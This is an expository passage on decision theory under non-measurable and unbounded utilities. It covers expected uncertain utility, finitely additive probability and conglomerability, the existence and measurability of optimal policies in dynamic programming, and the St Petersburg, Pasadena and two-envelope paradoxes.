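Gul and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Expected Uncertain Utility Theory*, replace each uncertain prize with an interval and then take an ordinary expectation. The agent has a probability measure for "ideal" events, those for which Savage's sure-thing principle holds. Under that principle, the ranking of two acts must not depend on the prizes they give where they agree. Suppose the ideal events here are those with a fair-coin probability.

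The mixed bet can be evaluated by bounding it between two measurable functions. The lower envelope is the greatest measurable function below the bet, and the upper envelope is the least one above it. Their expectations are the bet's inner and outer expectations. Apart from null sets, the largest measurable set on which the bet certainly pays 1 is [11], and the largest on which it certainly pays 0 is [00]. On the remaining cylinders, [01] and [10], no measurable subset of positive probability guarantees either prize, so the agent knows only that the prize lies between 0 and 1. The lower envelope therefore equals 1 on [11] and 0 elsewhere, while the upper envelope equals 0 on [00] and 1 elsewhere.

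The last step is to integrate an interval utility u(x, y), the value of knowing only that the prize lies between x and y. For the mixed bet, the result is

¼u(1, 1) + ¼u(0, 0) + ½u(0, 1).

With u(0, 0) = 0, u(1, 1) = 1 and u(0, 1) = 0.4, the mixed bet is worth 0.45 and the parity bet 0.4. For any bet with only these two prizes, the theory agrees with the Hurwicz criterion if α = u(0, 1), but α need not be 1/2.

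This freedom helps describe how people choose in an experiment proposed by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or green" than on "red or green". With u(0, 1) = 0.4, the bet on red is worth 0.333 and the bet on blue 0.267, while "blue or green" is worth 0.667 and "red or green" 0.6. No additive probability can produce both preferences. The Hurwicz criterion with α = 1/2 gives the two bets in each pair the same value.

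In *Measurable Ambiguity*, an earlier draft, Gul and Pesendorfer (2008) explain why only the worst and best possible prizes matter. They assume that bets on any two sets like A are equally good. Suppose remainders 0, 1 and 2 pay 0, 1/2 and 1. Lowering the middle prize to 0 leaves a bet on remainder 2, and raising it to 1 leaves a bet on remainders 1 and 2. These two bets are equally good by assumption. The original bet is at least as good as the first and no better than the second, so all three have the same value.

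Goodsell and Nebel defend a principle that rules this out. Under it, one bet is better than another if it never pays less and has a nonzero chance of paying more. Gul and Pesendorfer require a preference only when one bet pays more in every state.

Grant, Liu and Yang (2024), in *A Comment on: "Expected Uncertain Utility"*, found two gaps in the 2014 characterisation. The axioms don't guarantee that countable unions of ideal events are ideal, though the proof uses this to show that envelopes exist. They also don't guarantee that the interval utility is the same in every state. In a coin version of the comment's counterexample, the agent gives the lower and upper envelopes equal weight if the first toss is 0, but weights of 2/3 and 1/3 if it is 1. A bet on "the first toss is 0 and p = 1" is then worth 1/4, and a bet on "the first toss is 1 and p = 1" is worth 1/6. This agent satisfies all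 the original axioms, but expected uncertain utility would give the two bets equal value.

The comment repairs the theorem with two stronger axioms. One extends a continuity condition from ideal acts to all acts. The other requires that if a sure amount is as good as a bet like the parity bet, it remains as good when both are confined to any ideal event. The formula for evaluating bets doesn't change.

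Grant, Roorda and Yang (2025), in *Expected balanced uncertain utility*, change the formula as well. Their envelope keeps the whole set of possible prizes. To construct it, they first assign the largest measurable sets that guarantee a single prize, then those that guarantee one of two prizes, and so on, each time leaving out what is already assigned. For the bet that pays 0, 1/2 or 1 according to the remainder, the envelope is {0, 1/2, 1} almost everywhere, so its value can differ from that of the parity bet.

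The utility U(Y, v) of a set of prizes Y can also depend on the value v of the whole bet. We can set U({1}, v) = 1 − v and U({0}, v) = −v. The bet's value is then the v that makes the expected U equal to zero. Suppose U({0, 1}, v) = 0.3 − 0.8v. The parity bet is then worth 0.375. A bet that pays 1 if the first toss is 1, and otherwise pays 1 exactly when p = 1, satisfies

½(1 − v) + ½(0.3 − 0.8v) = 0,

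so its value is about 0.722, compared with 0.6875 if we simply average 1 and 0.375. If the utility of a single prize also depends on v, the theory can accommodate the paradox of Maurice Allais. Many people choose a sure million over an 89% chance of one million with a 10% chance of five million, but prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Expected utility doesn't allow this combination.

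### Giving every set a probability

Savage's theorem gives every set of states a probability, at the cost of countable additivity. To include A, we first choose any number x from 0 to 1. Every set that we can build from A and the Borel sets consists of the members of some Borel set B with p = 1 and the members of some Borel set C with p = 0. We give it the probability

xP(B) + (1 − x)P(C).

This doesn't depend on which B and C we use to describe the set. If B and B′ contain the same sequences with p = 1, they differ only in sequences with p = 0, and any Borel set of such sequences has probability zero. The new probability agrees with P on Borel sets and gives A probability x.

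This extension is still countably additive. With x = 1/2, parity behaves like one more fair toss, independent of all the others. The proof that A has no fair-coin probability doesn't apply to the extension, because the proof's last step works only for sets generated by cylinders.

We can extend the probability to every subset of Cantor space by continuing to add sets in a transfinite sequence. At each step, the new set can have any value between its current inner and outer measures. The result is finitely additive but may not be countably additive. Gul and Pesendorfer's 2008 draft cites Garrett Birkhoff's theorem that, under the continuum hypothesis, no countably additive probability on all the subsets gives each individual sequence probability zero.

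Dorr notes Enrique Ruspini's result that the inner and outer measures of a set are the lower and upper limits of its probability under all coherent extensions. An agent that follows Savage's postulates thus has a precise value for the parity bet, but the fair-coin measure is consistent with any value from 0 to 1.

Symmetry can narrow the choice of extension. From any extension, we can average the probabilities of the 2ⁿ versions of a set obtained by flipping any subset of the first n tosses. A generalised limit of these averages as n grows is an extension whose probabilities don't change when we flip a toss. It gives A probability 1/2, because flipping the first toss swaps A with its complement. It gives each remainder of D probability 1/3, because the number of ones in the first n tosses is spread almost evenly over the three remainders when n is large.

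| The bet pays 1 if | Hurwicz, α = 1/2 | Expected uncertain utility, u(0, 1) = 0.4 | Flip-invariant extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1/2 | 0.4 | 1/2 |
| the first toss is 1 and p = 1 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 1/4 |
| D has remainder 0 | 1/2 | 0.4 | 1/3 |
| D has remainder 0 or 1 | 1/2 | 0.4 | 2/3 |

Additivity and symmetry aren't always compatible. Binmore explains that a finitely additive extension can respect all rotations of a circle, but not all rotations of a sphere. Felix Hausdorff divided almost all of a sphere into three sets, such that a rotation can take each set onto either of the others or onto the union of the other two. Goodsell and Nebel note that coin tosses have the same problem if every rearrangement of infinitely many tosses counts as a symmetry. They recommend keeping additivity and giving up symmetry for non-measurable sets. Thong (2023), in *Consequences of Assigning Non-Measurable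 Sets Imprecise Probabilities*, shows that under the interval approach in three dimensions, the relation "at most as probable as" must violate either transitivity or additivity.

### A fair lottery on the positive integers

The flip-invariant extension contains a fair lottery with countably many tickets. A sequence's ticket is the finite set F of positions where it differs from the representative of its class. Flipping the tosses in F turns the representatives into the sequences with ticket F, so all tickets have the same probability. That probability must be zero, since otherwise finitely many tickets would total more than 1, even though every sequence has a ticket.

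If we number the tickets, this is a fair lottery on the positive integers. *Uniform probability in cosmology* (Wenmackers, 2023) discusses such lotteries because similar problems arise in cosmological models with infinitely many "pocket universes". Countable additivity rules out such a lottery, since the tickets' equal probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity. Bruno de Finetti considered this an important argument against requiring countable additivity.

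Finite additivity allows such a lottery. For example, one can set the probability of each set to its natural density, the limit of the share of the first n integers that belong to it, wherever that limit exists. The even numbers then have probability 1/2. Generalised limits extend this to all sets, but different generalised limits can give different probabilities to a set with no natural density, such as the numbers whose first digit is 1.

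Now consider a gamble that pays 1 if the winning number is a multiple of 4 and loses 1 otherwise. Its expected value is 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. But we can also divide the integers into groups of three, each with two multiples of 4:

{4, 8, 1}, {12, 16, 2}, {20, 24, 3}, {28, 32, 5}, …

Every positive integer belongs to exactly one group. If the three numbers in a group are equally likely, the gamble has expected value 1/3 given any group. An agent that holds the gamble would pay 0.4 to get rid of it. After learning which group contains the number, the agent would pay 0.3 to get the gamble back, whatever the group. It then holds the same gamble as before but has lost 0.7.

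An expectation is conglomerable if it always lies between the lowest and highest conditional expectations given the cells of a partition. Countable additivity guarantees this for bounded gambles and countable partitions. Without it, conglomerability can fail even when every cell has positive probability, unlike in the example, where each group has probability zero and the usual formula for conditional probability doesn't apply. Suppose we toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, we pick the number n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and if it lands tails, we use the fair lottery. Each n has probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, all of which comes from heads, so heads is certain given any number. A gamble that pays 1 on heads and loses 2 on tails therefore has expected value −1/2 overall but 1 given every number.

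The parity bet has the same problem. The function p equals 1 exactly when the ticket F has an odd number of positions, and we can divide the tickets into groups of three so that p = 1 for two tickets in each group. If the tickets in a group are equally likely, p = 1 has probability 2/3 given each group, but probability 1/2 overall. A bet that wins 1 when p = 1 and loses 1.5 otherwise then has expected value 1/6 given each group, but −1/4 overall.

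Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proved in 1984 that if a probability on a σ-algebra is finitely but not countably additive, it fails to be conglomerable for some countable partition.

A defender of finite additivity can reply that such failures don't affect an agent that learns only the results of tosses. The extension is still countably additive on Borel sets. For any countable partition into Borel events, the total probability of the cells after the nth tends to zero as n grows, so the expectation of a bounded bet is the sum of the cells' contributions, even if the bet is non-measurable. For the failure in the example to arise, the agent would have to learn a group of tickets, which no finite number of tosses can reveal.

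Finite additivity is also useful in statistical theory. *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory* proves that, with finitely additive probabilities, every decision problem with losses bounded below has a minimal complete class of Bayes rules. This is a smallest set of rules that contains an improvement on every rule outside it, and each rule in the set minimises expected loss under some prior.

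### Is probability the wrong logic?

Norton draws a different conclusion from the fair lottery. We could renumber the tickets so that the groups of three become {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and so on. The winning tickets would then have density 2/3 instead of 1/4. According to Norton, the lottery is fair only if true statements about chances stay true however the tickets are renumbered, so neither density can be the chance of winning.

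The chance of a set then depends only on how many tickets it contains and how many it leaves out. All infinite sets with infinite complements have the same chance, so the even numbers are no more likely than the powers of ten. Finite sets have lower chances and sets with finite complements have higher ones. None of these chances are probabilities. Norton applies this logic to Vitali sets, which divide an interval into countably many shifted copies of one set, much as the tickets F divide Cantor space.

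For coin-toss events like Blackwell and Diaconis's classification of records, Norton describes an even weaker logic with only two values, "supported" and "not supported", whose rules are those of a free ultrafilter. Norton accepts that this logic is weak and admits knowing of no realistic situation that would require it, but argues that it at least covers events to which the probability calculus assigns no probability.

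It is hard to base decisions on such chances. Applied to the tickets F, the lottery logic gives p = 1 and p = 0 the same chance. Bets on each of them together pay 1 for certain, which suggests that each bet is worth 1/2. Bets on the three remainders of D also pay 1 together, so the same reasoning suggests that each is worth 1/3. But each remainder has the same chance as p = 1, so these values can't both follow from chances alone. The logic therefore doesn't determine whether to take the parity bet or a sure 0.3.

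## Does a best policy exist, and can its value be integrated?

There may be no best policy, even when every policy has a well-defined expected utility. If the agent chooses after learning something, the value of its best choice is a function of what it has learned, and this function may not be Borel.

### No best time to act

In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent either waits or acts at each step. If it first acts at step t, it receives a utility of 1 − 1/t and nothing else. Acting first at step 2 gives 0.5, and acting first at step 100 gives 0.99. Acting one step later is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets 0. The least upper bound of the expected utilities is 1, and no policy reaches it. Randomising the waiting time doesn't help, because an average of numbers below 1 is still below 1.

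If we record waiting as 0 and acting as 1, the utility is 1 − 1/T, or 0 on the all-zero sequence. It is discontinuous there, since after any number of zeros the agent could still get almost 1. Discounting makes it continuous. If a reward at step t is multiplied by 0.9ᵗ, the best time to act is step 4, which is worth 0.492, compared with 0.486 for step 3 and 0.472 for step 5.

The wrong kind of discounting can make an agent wait forever even though it has a best plan at every step. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes a similar problem in which acting at step t gives a reward of t/(t + 1) and the agent counts only the present reward and the next one. At step 1 it plans to act at step 2, because 2/3 is more than 1/2. At step 2 it prefers to act at step 3, and it keeps postponing in this way, so it never gets a reward.

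### Existence by compactness

If there are finitely many actions and percepts and the utility function u is continuous, then a best policy exists. Under these assumptions u is bounded, so the expected utilities have a finite least upper bound S. Let π₁, π₂, π₃, … be deterministic policies whose expected utilities tend to S.

There are only finitely many ways to act at the first step, so infinitely many of these policies act the same way there. Among those, infinitely many also agree with each other on how to act at the second step after every possible history, and so on. The shared choices define a policy π*, and for every n, infinitely many of the πₖ agree with π* for the first n steps.

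Given ε > 0, choose n so that the first n steps of a record determine u to within ε. If πₖ agrees with π* for those steps, both policies give the same probabilities to the possible records of length n, so their expected utilities differ by at most ε. Since k can be as large as we like, the expected utility of π* is at least S − ε. This holds for every ε, so the expected utility of π* equals S.

Lattimore and Hutter give essentially this argument for discounted rewards, and Wyeth and Hutter use it for continuous utility functions in general. A randomised policy's expected utility can't exceed S either, because it is an average over deterministic policies. The agent could draw all its random numbers before the first step and then follow a deterministic policy. Yu (2022), in *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control*, proves that randomised policies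 can be represented this way in a much more general setting.

Having only finitely many moves available at each step matters as much as continuity. If the agent could name any positive integer t in a single move and receive 1 − 1/t, there would again be no best choice.

Lattimore and Hutter also state their theorem for discount weights with an infinite total, provided that the expected remaining reward tends to zero under each policy. This condition is too weak, because the waiting example satisfies it without any discounting: no reward remains once the agent has acted, and an agent that never acts gets none. The proof works if the remaining reward tends to zero uniformly over all policies, as it does when rewards are bounded and the weights have a finite total.

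A best policy exists even if u is bounded and only upper semicontinuous, meaning that for every record ω and every ε > 0, some prefix of ω has no continuation with utility above u(ω) + ε. Construct π* as before, and let Mₙ(ω) be the least upper bound of u over all records that share the first n steps of ω. If πₖ agrees with π* for n steps, then Mₙ has the same expectation under both policies, and this expectation is at least the expected utility of πₖ. Hence the expectation of Mₙ under π* is at least S. As n grows, Mₙ decreases to u, so by monotone convergence the expected utility of π* is also at least S.

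If waiting forever paid 1 in the first example, the utility would be upper semicontinuous and waiting forever would be the best policy. But a best policy can exist without upper semicontinuity. The utility in Demski's button example, which rewards a press on any day, is not upper semicontinuous, yet pressing the button on the first day is a best policy.

### Settling for almost the best

If S is finite, some policies come within any positive margin of it, by the definition of a least upper bound. In the waiting example, acting at step 100 or later is enough for a margin of 0.01. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the margin, and whatever policy the agent then follows, it knows of a better one. This approach fails if the expected utilities have no upper bound. For example, if acting at step t started a run of t rewards of 1, S would be infinite and no policy would come within a finite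 margin of it.

An agent also can't check that its policy is close to the best by looking at one step at a time. In the waiting example, the least upper bound of what the agent can still get is 1 after any number of waits. No single wait lowers this bound, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

With a discount factor β below 1, checking each step does work. Light (2026), in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, proves that a policy is within ε of the best if each of its choices loses at most ε(1 − β). A loss k steps from now counts for only βᵏ of its size, so the total loss is at most

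ε(1 − β)(1 + β + β² + …) = ε.

For β = 0.9 and a total margin of 0.01, each choice may lose up to 0.001.

### A best value that is not Borel

Now suppose the agent sees a state x before it chooses an action a, and receives r(x, a). The value of the state is

v(x) = sup r(x, a) over all actions a.

To calculate the expected utility before seeing x, we have to integrate v, so v must be measurable. If there are countably many actions and r is Borel, then v is Borel too. This is because v(x) > t exactly when r(x, a) > t for some a, so the set where v > t is a countable union of Borel sets.

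With uncountably many actions, the union may not be Borel. Light presents a 1965 example by the statistician David Blackwell, in which states and actions are numbers between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 if the pair (x, a) lies in a certain Borel set B, and 0 otherwise. The value is then 1 on the projection of B, which is the set of all x such that (x, a) is in B for some a. Some Borel sets have projections that are not Borel.

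We can construct such a set with a game on Cantor space. We number all pairs (p, q) in which p is a string of bits and q is an equally long, non-empty string of positive integers. Each infinite binary sequence x then encodes a list that contains the jth pair if and only if the jth bit of x is 1. The agent sees x and names an infinite sequence a of positive integers, which can be written in bits by coding each number n as n − 1 zeros followed by a 1. It wins 1 if, for every k ≥ 1, the first k bits of x and the first k terms of a form a pair on x's own list. Winning means meeting countably many conditions, each of which depends on finitely many bits, so the set of winning pairs (x, a) is Borel.

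Let W be the set of states in which the agent can win. To show that W is not Borel, let W(c) be the set of states x in which the agent could win if the game used the list encoded by c instead of the one encoded by x. Every Borel set equals W(c) for some c. This is clear for cylinders, and if it holds for countably many sets, it also holds for their union and intersection. For the union, the first term of a can specify which of the sets contains x. For the intersection, a can interleave winning sequences for all the sets. If W were Borel, its complement would also be Borel and would equal W(c) for some c. But c belongs to W exactly when it belongs to W(c), so c would belong to W exactly when it belongs to the complement of W, which is impossible.

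It follows that no Borel policy wins in every state where winning is possible. If f were such a policy, v(x) would equal r(x, f(x)), which is a Borel function of x. Requiring a policy only to come within some margin below 1 of v(x) doesn't help, since the only rewards are 0 and 1.

Under the fair-coin measure, however, there is a Borel policy that almost surely wins. At each turn, the agent names the smallest number that gives a pair on the list. Almost surely, infinitely many numbers do so at every turn, so the agent never gets stuck. In some states the agent gets stuck but could have won by choosing differently earlier. These states have probability zero under the fair-coin measure, but may have positive probability under another measure.

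### Analytic and universally measurable sets

A set is analytic if it is the projection of a Borel set. Every Borel set is analytic, and W is analytic but not Borel. A set is universally measurable if, for every probability measure P on the Borel sets, its inner and outer measures under P are equal. Nikolai Lusin proved that all analytic sets are universally measurable. In *Any function I can actually write down is measurable, right?*, Hanson (2025) describes this result as roughly the strongest general theorem about measurability that the usual axioms of set theory can prove.

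The proof for W also uses compactness. Fix P and ε > 0. As n₁ grows, the set of states in which the agent can win with a first term of at most n₁ increases to W, and its outer measure tends to that of W. We can therefore choose n₁ so that the outer measure falls by at most ε/2, then a bound n₂ on the second term so that it falls by at most another ε/4, and so on. Let C be the set of states in which, for every k, the agent can play k turns within these bounds without leaving the list.

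For each k, only finitely many plays are possible, so this condition defines a finite union of cylinders. Its probability is at least the outer measure of W minus ε. These unions shrink to C as k grows, so C satisfies the same lower bound. Because there are finitely many options at each turn, an agent that can play any finite number of turns can also play forever, so C lies inside W. The inner and outer measures of W therefore differ by at most ε, for every ε.

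A function v is universally measurable if the set where v > t is universally measurable for every t. For any probability measure P, some Borel function g then equals v outside a set of P-probability zero. *Schrödinger bridge with transport relaxation* (2026) defines the expectation of v under P as the expectation of g, which is the same for every choice of g because any two choices differ only on a null set. In the game, the value has expectation 1 under the fair-coin measure. Different measures may require different functions g, but the probability that v > t is well defined for every t under all of them. This removes the earlier worry that a non-Borel utility function might have an expectation under one policy and not under another.

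### Dynamic programming

Dynamic programming finds the value of a long problem by working out the best choice at one step, given the value of what follows. If f(s) is a provisional value for each state s, one round replaces it with

(Tf)(s) = sup over a of [r(s, a) + β × expected f(next state)].

This makes sense at every round only if Tf is measurable enough to integrate in the next one. Tf need not be Borel even when f is, since T can turn the zero function into the value of Blackwell's problem, which isn't Borel. The class of universally measurable functions is too broad, because a projection of a universally measurable set need not be universally measurable.

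Dimitri Bertsekas and Steven Shreve, building on work by Blackwell and others, based the theory on upper semianalytic functions, which are functions f for which the set where f > t is analytic for every t. If rewards are bounded and upper semianalytic, and the probabilities of the next state are Borel functions of s and a, then the expression in brackets is upper semianalytic. Taking the supremum preserves this property, because the set where Tf exceeds t is the projection of the set where the bracket exceeds t. Changing f by at most δ changes Tf by at most βδ, so applying T repeatedly gives functions that converge uniformly to a function V with TV = V, and V is also upper semianalytic. Light shows that V is the value of the whole problem.

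The agent also needs a measurable way to pick actions. In the game, it can name at each turn the smallest number that keeps winning possible. For any given beginning of a, the set of states in which the agent can still win is analytic, so this rule is universally measurable, and it wins in every state in W. The Jankov–von Neumann selection theorem gives a similar rule for any analytic set. To get within ε of a supremum, the agent can take the largest multiple of ε that some action's reward exceeds, then apply such a rule to the set of actions whose reward exceeds that multiple.

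Many applications don't need this machinery. Light notes that a Borel best policy exists if rewards are upper semicontinuous, transitions are continuous, and the permitted actions in each state form a compact set that varies suitably with the state. Continuity can also reduce a supremum over uncountably many actions to one over a countable dense set.

Recent work uses the framework where such conditions fail. Yu (2021) proves in *Average-Cost Optimality Results for Borel-Space Markov Decision Processes with Universally Measurable Policies* that policies within any margin of the best exist for long-run average costs, where the compactness proof above doesn't apply. Yu's 2022 paper extends this to criteria that account for risk. The policies are near-best from every starting state, while earlier theorems about Borel policies covered only almost every state under a given starting distribution.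 The weaker guarantee is sometimes enough. For example, *Controlled Interacting Branching Diffusion Processes* (2026) uses the selection theorem to get a Borel choice of near-best controls for almost every starting condition. Yüksel (2018) uses universally measurable value functions in *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control* to justify dynamic programming for teams whose members each have only part of the information.

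### Opponents and limits

The framework no longer suffices when an opponent chooses after the agent. The value is then a supremum of infima, and the set where it exceeds a threshold can involve the projection of the complement of a projection. Kurt Gödel showed that in one model of set theory such a set can be non-measurable. Hanson gives an explicit example that starts from a polynomial of degree 7 with integer coefficients. Taking alternating infima and suprema, over real numbers and then whole numbers, produces a function whose measurability can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms. For a class of control problems with an opponent, Yu obtains near-best policies by adding the axiom of analytic determinacy, which implies that one player has a winning strategy in every infinite game of a certain kind.

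Even without an opponent, the optimal value can still fail to be integrable if the rewards are universally measurable but not upper semianalytic. In *Universally Measurable Sets and Correlated Equilibria*, Zoble (2026) takes a set A with no fair-coin probability, a set N that has probability zero under every measure that gives each single sequence probability zero, and a one-to-one function h from A onto N. The reward is 1 if the state x is in A and the action is h(x), and 0 otherwise.

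No measurable policy has a positive expected reward. If one did, it would choose h(x) with positive probability. Since h is one-to-one, these choices would have a distribution on N that gives no single sequence positive probability, which contradicts the choice of N. All measurable policies are therefore equally good in expectation, although the agent could get a reward of 1 in every state in A. The value of the best action is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, so it has no expectation.

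Zoble proves that this conflict cannot occur for Borel rewards, because a policy already chooses a best action in almost every state if no measurable change to it would raise its expected reward. For rewards measurable with respect to the σ-algebra generated by the analytic sets, the answer depends on which axioms of set theory are assumed. The conflict occurs in Gödel's constructible universe, but a form of determinacy rules it out.

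## When is the expected utility infinite or undefined?

A measurable utility function can fail to have a finite expected value if it is unbounded. There are four cases, depending on whether its positive part u⁺ and its negative part u⁻ have finite expectations. The examples are functions of T, the position of the first 1, under the fair-coin measure:

| E(u⁺) | E(u⁻) | E(u) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
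| finite | finite | E(u⁺) − E(u⁻) | T, with expected value 2 |
| infinite | finite | ∞ | 2ᵀ |
| finite | infinite | −∞ | −2ᵀ |
| infinite | infinite | undefined | (−2)ᵀ |

Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* illustrates these cases with a diagram. Each state gets a bar whose width is the state's probability and whose height is its utility, with negative utilities below the axis. The expected utility is the area above the axis minus the area below it, which is undefined when both areas are infinite.

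Functions of T are always measurable, since the sequences with T = n form a cylinder. If the coin can show a 1 at all, the all-zero sequence has probability zero, and the integral of a utility g(T) reduces to the series

g(1)P(T = 1) + g(2)P(T = 2) + g(3)P(T = 3) + …

with the positive and negative terms added up separately.

### The St Petersburg game

In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli asked Pierre Rémond de Montmort about a game in which someone rolls a die until a 6 comes up. The prizes for 1, 2, 3, … rolls could be 1, 2, 4, 8, … or 1, 3, 9, 27, … or the squares or the cubes. Montmort replied that such problems "have no difficulty", but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, he never did the calculation. The squares have expected value 66 and the cubes 1,086. But if the prizes double, the nth contributes (1/6)(5/3)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected value. These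 contributions grow with n, so their sum is infinite.

Gabriel Cramér replaced the die with a coin in 1728, and Daniel Bernoulli discussed the problem in 1738 in the journal of the St Petersburg academy, which gave the game its name. In the modern version, the player receives 2ᵀ units of utility. Each possible value n of T contributes 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1, so the expected utility is 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞, which exceeds every possible prize. An agent that maximises expected utility would give up any finite amount of utility to play, even though it has a 3/4 chance of winning at most 4 units.

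Daniel Bernoulli's solution was to distinguish money from utility. If the prize is 2ᵀ dollars and utility is the logarithm of the prize to base 10, the expected utility is about 0.301 × E(T) = 0.602, the same as for a sure 4 dollars. But the paradox returns if the prize is 10 to the power 2ᵀ dollars, as an older version of the encyclopedia's entry shows. The first three prizes are then $100, $10,000 and $100 million, with utilities of 2, 4 and 8.

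Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the game is lying, because no bank can cover every prize. If the bank pays at most 2ᴺ, the expected prize is only N + 1. With a limit of 2²⁴, about 17 million, it is 25, and Ian Hacking estimated that few people would pay even $25 to play. Hájek and Smithson replied that the expectation is still infinite if there is any positive probability that the promise is credible. This is correct if the agent gives positive probability to a bank with no limit. But an agent can be certain that there is a limit and still think it might be arbitrarily high. If the limit is 2ᴺ with N unknown, the expected prize is E(N) + 1. For example, it is 3 if N = n has probability 2⁻ⁿ for every n ≥ 1.

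### The same utility under other coins

For a coin that shows 1 with probability θ, the nth term of the series is θ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻¹ × 2ⁿ. Each term is 2(1 − θ) times the one before, so

E(2ᵀ) = 2θ/(2θ − 1) if θ > 1/2,

and the expectation is infinite if θ is 1/2 or less. It is 3 for θ = 3/4 and 51 for θ = 0.51. The encyclopedia mentions a "Moscow game" with θ = 0.4, in which each term is 20% larger than the previous one. Large prizes are more likely in this game than with a fair coin, but both games have expected utility ∞.

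Integrability therefore depends on both the utility function and the measure. T has expectation 1/θ for every positive θ, while 3ᵀ has a finite expectation only if θ is above 2/3. A tiny change in the measure can also turn a finite expectation into an infinite one. Mixing any probability measure with the fair-coin measure, giving the fair coin a weight of one in a billion, changes no event's probability by more than one in a billion, but the St Petersburg utility has infinite expectation under the mixture.

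### The Pasadena game

Nover and Hájek, in *Vexing expectations* (2004), introduced a game in which large gains alternate with large losses. Its utility under the fair coin is

u = (−1)ᵀ⁻¹ × 2ᵀ/T,

so the player wins 2 if T = 1, loses 2 if T = 2, wins 8/3 if T = 3, loses 4 if T = 4, and so on. Multiplying by the probabilities gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which converges to ln 2, or about 0.69. But the positive terms 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + … have an infinite sum, and so do the negative ones. The expected utility is therefore undefined.

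The sum ln 2 depends on the order of the terms. If two negative terms follow each positive one, the series becomes

(1 − 1/2) − 1/4 + (1/3 − 1/6) − 1/8 + (1/5 − 1/10) − 1/12 + …

The brackets equal 1/2, 1/6, 1/10 and so on, so every term is half the corresponding term in the original series, and the sum is half of ln 2. Bernhard Riemann showed how to reach any other total. To get 1.2, we add positive terms until the sum exceeds 1.2, then negative terms until it falls below, and repeat. The partial sums begin 1, 1.333, 0.833, 1.033, 1.176, 1.287, 1.037. We can always cross 1.2 again because the positive terms and the negative terms each have an infinite sum, and the overshoots shrink to zero because the terms do.

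It is disputed whether the order of the tosses should settle the game's expected utility. *Putting Expectations in Order* (2007) argues that decision theory should be sensitive to order, and that the problem is a conflict between several verdicts rather than the lack of one. Nover and Hájek imagine the payoffs written on cards, one for each value of T. If someone drops the cards and stacks them in a different order, the game is still the same. A game without tosses could also have the same payoffs. For example, it could depend on where a dart lands, uniformly between 0 and 1, and pay 2 for the first half of the interval, −2 for the next quarter, 8/3 for the next eighth, and so on.

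The dart and the coin give each payoff the same probability, so the order of the tosses can't matter in a theory where value depends only on these probabilities. The conflict between verdicts also disappears if the expectation is a Lebesgue integral, because the integral does not exist. An agent still has to decide whether to play, and *Perplexing expectations* (Hájek and Nover, 2006) argues, against Mark Colyvan, that this decision problem is well posed. Some decision theorists have proposed ways to rank such gambles without expected values.

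### A prior can make the expectation infinite

Suppose an agent is certain that its coin favours 1 but does not know by how much. Its prior for θ is uniform between 1/2 and 1, with 1/2 itself excluded. Every hypothesis then gives the St Petersburg utility a finite expectation. To find the average, let s = 2θ − 1, which is uniform between 0 and 1. The expectation given s is (1 + s)/s = 1 + 1/s, so the average is

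∫₀¹ (1 + 1/s) ds = ∞.

We get the same result by mixing the coins first. Under the mixture, T = n has probability

2⁻ⁿ × (2/n − 1/(n + 1)),

so it contributes 2/n − 1/(n + 1) to the expected utility. This is more than 1/n, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite.

The average grows slowly as the lower end of the prior's range approaches 1/2. It is about 7.2 for a uniform prior from 0.501 to 1, and about 14.1 for one from 0.500001 to 1. So the expected utility depends heavily on how much probability the agent assigns to biases that are very hard to tell apart from 1/2.

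The expected utility remains infinite after the agent watches any finite number of practice tosses of the same coin. Suppose the agent watches a million tosses, and three quarters of them are ones. Nearly all of its probability is now close to θ = 3/4, where the expected utility is 3. But the density is still positive near θ = 1/2, and any positive density there makes the integral infinite.

A different prior can avoid the problem. If the density of s is 2s instead of 1, the average is

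∫₀¹ 2s(1 + 1/s) ds = 3.

Both priors give a fair coin zero probability and differ only in how they spread probability over the favourable coins. A related problem occurs in economics, where Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, found that whether expected utility exists is sensitive to changes in prior information. CRRA (constant relative risk aversion) utility functions are a standard family that includes the logarithm.

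The problem does not require a continuum of hypotheses. Let hypothesis i have prior probability 2⁻ⁱ and say that θ = 1/2 + 2⁻ⁱ. Its expected utility is 1 + 2ⁱ⁻¹, so it contributes more than 1/2 to the average, and the sum over all i is infinite. (An agent that considers every computable hypothesis faces a more severe version of this problem.)

### Two envelopes

The order of averaging can even change which act seems better. In the best-known example, one envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and we assume that utility equals the amount of money. You hold envelope A and may switch to envelope B. One might argue that if A contains x, then B is equally likely to contain 2x or x/2, so B is worth 1.25x on average and you should switch. But by the same argument, you should then switch back.

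The even odds are a mistake, because they would hold for every x only if all the possible pairs of amounts were equally likely, which countable additivity rules out. But *The two-envelope paradox* (Broome, 1995) shows that some ordinary priors still generate the paradox. In Broome's example, cited in *The Two-envelope Paradox* (Clark and Shackel, 2000), the smaller amount is 2ⁿ with probability 2ⁿ/3ⁿ⁺¹ for n = 0, 1, 2, …. We can generate this amount as 2ᵀ⁻¹, where T is the position of the first 1 in a sequence of tosses of a coin with θ = 1/3. A separate fair toss then decides which envelope gets the smaller amount.

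Suppose you find 2ᵏ in envelope A, with k at least 1. The smaller amount is either 2ᵏ or 2ᵏ⁻¹, and the prior probabilities of these are in the ratio 2 to 3. So

E(B | A = 2ᵏ) = 2/5 × 2ᵏ⁺¹ + 3/5 × 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 1.1 × 2ᵏ.

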